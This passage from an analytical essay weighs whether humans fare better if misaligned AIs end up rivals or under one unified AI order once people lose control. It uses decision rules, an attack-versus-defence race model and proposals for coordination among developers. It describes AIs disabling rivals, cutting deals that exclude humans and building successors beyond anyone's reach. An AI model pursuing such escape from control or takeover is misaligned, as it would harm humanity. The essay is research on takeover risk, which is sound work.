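These results can't be used directly in the lotteries, because Cappelen and colleagues don't count a loss of political control as destruction if people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. They would therefore count a mild unified AI order as a survival story, while many people in the 2026 survey would have counted it as permanent disempowerment.

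The same method shows how hard it is to estimate the chance of recovery. Suppose that humans recover only if four things happen: the AIs keep fighting for long enough, enough people survive, people have something an AI needs, and that AI keeps its promises to them. If each has a 56% chance, given that the earlier ones happen, the chance of recovery is about 10%. If each has an 18% chance, it is about 0.1%. Neither 56% nor 18% seems absurd, but they lead to opposite choices.

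Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a reply to Cappelen and colleagues, argues that someone with no idea how well the layers work should expect a higher chance of destruction than it might first seem, because of how the layers are related. For example, suppose all four layers have the same unknown chance of failing, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance that all four fail is then 20% on average, rather than the 6.25% found by multiplying their average failure rates of 50%, because when one layer is weak, the others are too.

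Grossi also distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that affect any such estimate. In decision theory, option uncertainty usually means not knowing what an option would lead to, even when the circumstances are fixed. "Conflict" could mean ten years of sabotage or an afternoon of nuclear war. State-space uncertainty means not knowing whether the list of possibilities is complete. The illustrative lotteries, for instance, omit a lasting standoff between misaligned AIs. Cappelen and colleagues count such a standoff as one way humanity might survive, but doubt it would last because new abilities would keep upsetting the balance.

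*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic harm from AI is incomplete lists of possible outcomes. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one government exercise, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta, given the street corner, the wind speed and the amount of radioactive caesium. Similar work on wars between AIs could reveal outcomes that nobody has considered and expose stories that sound convincing only because they are vague. But while insurers know what buildings and medical care cost, they have no such records for what a victorious AI would do with people.

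### Choosing with a range of odds

One response to unknown odds is to average them, but the result depends on how the possible values are weighted. Suppose the chance of recovery could be anything from 0.1% to 10%, with any change in it offset by the chance of extinction. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average is 5.05%, and conflict has an expected value of about 5.1. If ranges with the same ratio between their endpoints are equally likely, such as 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%, the average is about 2.1%, and conflict is worth about 2.2, barely more than the unified order. Ignorance of the odds alone gives no reason to prefer either average.

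Two well-known rules use the whole range instead. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the first, maximin expected utility, its standard form in 1989. Under this rule, a decision-maker calculates each option's expected value under every set of probabilities they consider possible, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

Suppose Lohn's die pays £60 for a star. The average payout could be anywhere from £10 to £40, so someone using maximin would rather have £20 for certain. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain this choice, because the same person might pay £29 for a coin toss that pays £60 for heads, where they know the odds.

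For a chance of recovery p, conflict is worth

100p + (0.54 × 2) − (0.01 × 100) = 100p + 0.08.

That is 0.18 when p is 0.1% and 10.08 when p is 10%. Unity is worth 2 throughout, so maximin chooses unity.

The second rule, incomplete preference, ranks one option above another only if it has the higher expected value under every set of probabilities in the range. Conflict is better than unity when p is 10% and worse when p is 0.1%, so the rule ranks neither above the other. This does not mean that the two are equally good. If the value of unity rose from 2 to 2.5, someone who had been indifferent would now choose unity, but the rule would still rank neither option above the other.

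| What people think possible | Value of conflict | Value of unity | Maximin | Incomplete preference |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Recovery 0.1–10% | 0.18 to 10.08 | 2 | Unity | No verdict |
| Recovery 2–10% | 2.08 to 10.08 | 2 | Conflict | Conflict |
| Recovery 0.1–1.5% | 0.18 to 1.58 | 2 | Unity | Unity |
| Recovery 0.1–10%, bleak survival worth 20 | 9.9 to 19.8 | 20 | Unity | Unity |
| Recovery 0.1–10%, unity spares humans 5–100% of the time | 0.18 to 10.08 | 0.1 to 2 | Conflict | No verdict |

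Maximin depends entirely on the bottom of the range. Raising it from 0.1% to 2% reverses the choice, and the rule doesn't specify where the bottom should be. Maximin can also seem too pessimistic, since it ignores the possibility that conflict is worth 10. A compromise is to take a weighted average of each option's lowest and highest values. Conflict then scores higher unless the lowest value gets more than about 82% of the weight.

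In the last row, maximin selects conflict because the worst estimate for unity is lower than the worst estimate for conflict, but the two estimates are inconsistent. If a single ruler would spare humans only 5% of the time, the winner of a war would probably be no more likely to spare them. If bleak survival under conflict also depends on that 5%, and the people who aren't spared die, the lowest value of conflict drops to about −0.85, and maximin selects unity again.

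Incomplete preference reflects ignorance more accurately, but it leaves people without an answer when they may need one. Truman Bewley, the economist who developed this approach in the 1980s, suggested that people keep their current plan unless an alternative is better on every estimate. People living under a unified order would then keep it, and people in a conflict world would not try to end the war, even if both groups had the same values and evidence.

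The fourth row shows that people can sometimes choose without knowing the odds. If bleak survival is worth more than about 19.6, unity is better at every chance of recovery up to 10%. Conflict is better throughout that range only if bleak survival is worth less than about −2, which is somewhat worse than no life. Between those values, the choice depends on the chance of recovery, which nobody knows how to measure.

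## Whether anyone could steer toward rivalry or unity

A preference between conflict and unity is only useful if somebody can act on it. Once AIs are beyond human command, people can't decide how many there are or how they treat one another. Companies and governments can influence both beforehand by shaping who builds powerful AI, how far apart the projects are and how developers train the systems. But they would have to act before knowing whether the AIs will be misaligned, so a policy that helps in one case could do a lot of damage in the other.

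### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who tentatively think rivalry is safer, spend most of their paper on what decides whether one AI ends up alone. Their model has two AIs. The first prepares an attack that would permanently disable the second, and the second prepares a defence. The lag is how much later the second AI starts its rise to power. The first AI prevails when

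attack time < lag + defence time.

In the model, both AIs also need the same amount of time to become powerful enough to prepare anything, so this time cancels out. A sudden rise in AI capabilities therefore doesn't favour unity by itself, but a long lag between the two AIs does. If defence takes longer to prepare than attack, the first AI wins even with no lag.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as normally distributed. If the lag averages 60, the attack 6 and the defence 3, unity is nearly certain. If the lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defence 3, the chance of unity is about 0.3%. The table changes only the average lag in the second example.

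| Average lag | Chance that one AI prevails |
|---:|---:|
| 15 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 24 | 25% |
| 27 | 50% |
| 30 | 75% |
| 40 | above 99% |

A change of ten units can decide the outcome near the threshold and make no difference elsewhere. In the first example, cutting the lag from 60 to 30 would still leave unity nearly certain, and the lag would have to fall to 3 before the odds were even. Anyone who wanted to preserve rivalry by helping the second developer catch up would need to know roughly how long an attack takes.

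Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards thinking that the first AI would win. In computer security, attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, because a defender who finds one flaw has probably not found the one the attacker will use. Heavy investment may reverse this by letting the defender find nearly all the flaws. In their example of someone who expects the lag to last months and both attack and defence to take days, the chance of unity is at least 92%.

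Finding the flaws first may not be enough if the fixes reach users too slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had already found the flaws and Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them.

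The simple model makes eight assumptions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein later relax four of them: that there are only two AIs, that the first can only attack and the second only defend, that both do so as soon as they can, and that both know which is ahead. They keep the other four for most of the paper: that an attack succeeds exactly when the defence is unfinished, that there is only one round, that neither AI sees what the other has chosen, and that the two cannot bargain to avoid the fight.

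The model also predicts only whether several AIs survive. Two AIs that have finished building their defences might fight, trade or ignore each other, so a policy that prevents one AI from winning doesn't necessarily produce a conflict world.

### What could change the result

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein derive several ways to make it less likely that one AI defeats the rest. They add that people who think unity is safer can do the opposite.

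| Step | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Find and patch flaws before release | Shortens defence time |
| Add more developers | Shortens the lag |
| Limit the AIs' resources | Lengthens attack and defence times, but not the lag |
| Tell each AI less about its rivals | Lowers its confidence that an attack would work |
| Make sole rule less attractive to AIs | Lowers the gain from victory |
| Make failed attacks more costly | Raises the loss from defeat |
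| Leave each AI unsure whether it is ahead | Makes defence more attractive than attack |
| Build more varied AIs | Forces an attacker to prepare a separate attack on each |

A treaty that caps computing power could limit the AIs' resources. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the second AI lags the first by 51 days. The second AI is ready after 101 days, so the first wins by a day. If scarcity makes attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the second AI is ready after 126, so both survive. But a treaty might also slow the second developer's project. If the lag grew by 50% too, the second AI would be ready after 151.5 days, and the first would win again.

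In a fuller version of the model, an AI attacks only if that has a higher expected utility than its other options. Suppose it values sole rule at 100, coexistence at 40 and a failed attack at 30. It prefers attacking to coexistence if its chance of success is above one in seven. If retaliation lowered the value of a failed attack to −60, the AI would need a chance above 62.5%. Having more rivals also discourages attack, because an AI with an independent 80% chance of beating each of four rivals would beat all four only 41% of the time.

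Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think changing the AIs' beliefs and values may be more feasible than changing the three times directly. This is doubtful for values, because developers who could reliably stop an AI from wanting sole power could probably have prevented much of the misalignment too. The threat of retaliation avoids this problem because it works on an AI with almost any goals.

Telling AIs less about their rivals could also backfire. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein treats disagreement about who would win as a major cause of war and recommends measuring AI capabilities better. The same reasoning should apply to wars between AIs. Ignorance makes an attacker hesitate if AIs can't bargain, but if they can, it may stop them from finding a deal that both prefer to war. The effect of secrecy therefore depends on an assumption about bargaining that the first model keeps.

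### How close the developers are

The leading developers are close together by most measures. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of AI capability, which combines many tests, for about a year after March 2023. In data up to June 2026, no later model had led for much more than three months. A company can lead for longer than any one of its models, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro took first place from its own GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026.

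Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings based on which of two AI answers people preferred. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another. Under the usual chess rating formula, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. By August the race looked less even. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) put OpenAI and Anthropic in front, with Meta and Elon Musk's company gaining on them. Google's position had weakened after it lost senior researchers, including its chief scientist.

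Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, are a little further behind. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The gap is larger in cyber capabilities, which matter most for an attack by one AI on another. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, released in June, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

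A gap of three or four months could be long enough to decide a war. If the second AI lagged the first by 90 days and needed 3 days to mount a defence, the first would prevail with any attack that took less than 93 days. Today's close race would therefore preserve rivalry only if disabling another AI took months. The published gaps may also be a poor guide to this lag, because they compare released systems and companies may have stronger ones in private. A small lead could also grow if AIs improve themselves.

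### More developers and open weights

Publishing a model's weights is probably the quickest way to increase the number of people with powerful AI. It is also almost impossible to undo, since nobody can recall every copy. But copies of one model are likely to fail in the same way, so open release adds less variety than you would expect from the number of users.

People disagree about whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents breached its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that attackers adapt faster, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. In the model's terms, open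 weights shorten the lag, which favours rivalry, but may also shorten attack times, which favours unity.

Government policy so far covers only some AI models. The same article says a new voluntary White House framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones. A government that slowed only the closed developers would narrow the gap between them and open developers, whether or not it wanted more rivalry.

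*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that states aiming for one dominant power need secrecy, speed and heavy spending on military research, while states aiming for several need the opposite policies of verification, openness and agreements between nuclear powers. The essay is more about states than independent AIs, but it identifies a serious problem with pursuing unity by winning a race. A developer in a hurry has little time for safety work, which could make the single AI more likely to be misaligned.

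### Agreements among developers

Developers could also influence how their AIs deal with one another. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that developers may need to do this even if every AI is aligned. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war, though both would have regarded it as a catastrophe. AIs that faithfully served those governments might have done the same.

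AIs from different developers could learn conflicting ideas of fairness, like the two AIs that each took the other for a bully. People's ideas of fairness also differ. In experiments where one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing, average offers from Western students were typically 42–48%. Across fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25% to 57%. To settle which idea of fairness to use, AIs would have to bargain again, and the same disagreement could return.

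The Center thinks today's developers are in some ways better placed than their AIs to prevent this, because they know less about who would gain from each arrangement. Suppose two developers must choose a common bargaining standard. One standard is worth 3 to the first developer and 2 to the second, and the other is worth the reverse. A mismatch is worth nothing. If they choose at the same time and randomise in equilibrium, they fail to match 52% of the time. If neither can tell which standard favours it, both look equally good, and the developers can pick one in a short conversation.

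Knowing less helps only if the developers talk before building. When one developer is clearly ahead, it can choose first, and the other has strong reason to follow. In a close race, each may commit before seeing the other's choice. If they release a series of systems, each may hold out for its preferred standard, hoping the other will switch. In this simple model, agreement is most certain when one developer leads by a wide margin, which is also when its AI is most likely to end up without rivals.

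Developers could agree in two main ways. They could keep separate systems but make them compatible, for example by training them in similar environments or giving them the same rules for high-stakes negotiations. Or they could build one joint system, which would remove the need for bargaining between systems. The Center tentatively prefers a joint system because it would also end the race and be harder to back out of. But two organisations that merge have to agree on who is in charge, while a shared standard is largely self-enforcing, since a developer that abandons it also loses from the mismatch.

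The Center knows of no case where organisations merged just to solve a coordination problem. Countries have built large projects together, such as the Concorde airliner and CERN, the European physics laboratory, but for other reasons, such as cost. In its charter, OpenAI took a step towards joint development by promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to succeeding first, and to start assisting it. The Center suggests that limiting such promises to close races could avoid some side effects. Competition law may restrict both mergers and agreements on common rules.

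Some smaller steps require less trust. Developers could let their AIs negotiate with one another in shared tests before release, or could test each new system against existing ones. Requiring tests against existing systems would encourage later developers to adapt to earlier ones, but it could also make developers race to release first so that others have to adapt to them.

All of this would make war between AIs less likely, and a joint system would be a unified order from the start. If the AIs were aligned, that would be a large benefit. If they were misaligned, their compatibility might make it easier for them to reach a deal that excluded humans. Developers have to choose the training before they know whether the AIs will be aligned, so they can't choose peace for aligned AIs and rivalry for misaligned ones.

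### Variety and peaceful bargaining

Goldstein recommends almost the opposite for a war between AIs and humans. If AIs have very different architectures, they may find it harder to act together. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty because the mob can't coordinate. Goldstein also suggests giving AIs ties to particular human states, so that they don't form a state of their own.

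These ideas suit a period when humans still have power comparable to that of AIs. Goldstein deliberately leaves out AIs that are dramatically stronger, because strategy would do little to protect humans from them. Once humans can no longer control AIs, the variety that kept AIs from uniting against people could make them more likely to fight one another, and people could be harmed in the fighting.

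Goldstein's other main proposal is to limit how fast AI capabilities grow, especially growth that comes from AIs improving AIs. Powell links sudden power shifts to war, and slower growth would make such shifts less likely between humans and AIs, and probably between AIs too. It would also give developers longer to notice misalignment. But a cap works only if the developers who accept it can check that others have too.

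Limits on how AIs fight could matter more to humans than the number of AIs. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a simple game. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Human armies can base shared limits on borders, cities and civilians, but AIs may have none of these, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Moving data centres away from cities would remove one reason for an AI to strike where people live. The move would also help if AIs were aligned but their owners went to war.

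Developers could try to train the AIs to bargain less destructively, for example by adopting surrogate goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models ever endorse commitments that would later rule out such methods. It also suggests simple steps, such as adding good explanations of these methods to training data. A surrogate goal may work only if an AI adopts it before making other bargaining commitments.

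This work could also backfire, because training an AI to avoid premature commitments might make it too slow to adopt useful ones. The Center therefore concentrates on clear reasoning failures rather than on how models bargain in general, and admits that results from current models may not apply to later ones. Still, if the training replaced the 1% chance of a future worse than extinction in the illustrative conflict lottery with ordinary extinction, the expected value of conflict would rise by 1 point without anyone having to make conflict more likely.

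### Acting before anyone knows

A policy that encourages rivalry has to be judged on what it does if the AIs are aligned as well as if they aren't. Let m be the probability that they are misaligned, G the gain from rivalry in that case and c its cost if they are aligned. Rivalry is worth encouraging when

mG > (1 − m)c.

With the original numbers, conflict is 3.08 points ahead of unity, so G is 3.08. If m is 25%, c must be less than 0.25 × 3.08/0.75, or about 1.03.

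| Chance of misalignment | Largest acceptable cost if AIs are aligned |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 25% | 1.03 |
| 50% | 3.08 |
| 75% | 9.24 |

If an aligned future is worth 100, losing 1.03 is equivalent to adding about a 1% risk of extinction. Rivalry could easily add more risk than that. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a world in which AIs obey the people who control them, and concludes that humans could survive if there were only a handful of such superintelligences, run by a few governments. If that is right, successful alignment could make it disastrous to spread powerful AI widely.

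The calculation also favors rivalry by assuming that the policy is certain to replace unity with conflict whenever the AIs are misaligned. If it did so only one time in five, the expected gain would fall to a fifth. Some of the policy's downsides would shrink too, but others would remain. For instance, terrorists could still obtain published weights even if the AIs never became rivals.

Rivalry may make misalignment itself more likely, since competing developers have less time to test their systems. This matters far more than the difference between conflict and unity. Suppose the AIs are aligned 75% of the time, and that such a future is worth 100 whether or not the AIs are rivals. If misaligned AIs always form a unified order, the expected value is

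(0.75 × 100) + (0.25 × 2) = 75.5.

If they always fight, it is 76.27. But if encouraging rivalry also raised the chance of misalignment by one percentage point, that figure would fall by about 0.95, more than the gain of 0.77. The policy would do harm if it raised the chance of misalignment by more than about 0.8 points, even if it had no other harmful effect.

The same test applies to promoting unity. If bleak survival is worth 20, unity is 5.2 points better than conflict, so replacing conflict with unity raises the overall expected value by 1.3 when m is 25%. That gain disappears if the effort makes misalignment about 1.6 percentage points more likely, as a secret race for dominance could well do. A joint project might instead reduce the pressure to race. It could then be worth supporting even for someone who prefers conflict among misaligned AIs, because a small reduction in the chance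 of misalignment would outweigh the loss of rivalry.

### After the AIs can bargain

The AIs may change whatever people arrange beforehand. If they have a 90% chance of settling at once, as in the earlier example, rivalry is worth about 0.31 more than a single ruler, instead of 3.08. If the chance of misalignment is 25%, this reduces the largest acceptable loss in aligned futures from 1.03 to 0.10.

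Training might have a more lasting influence than the number of AIs. If incompatible ideas of fairness are hard for AIs to resolve, the choices developers make now could still shape how AIs deal with one another long after humans have lost control. But people who wanted humans to benefit from rivalry would find this influence hard to use, because they would have to build AIs that repeatedly failed to agree with one another but still honored agreements with much weaker humans. An AI that suffered from its inability to bargain would also have reason to build a successor that could bargain, and by then nobody could stop it.
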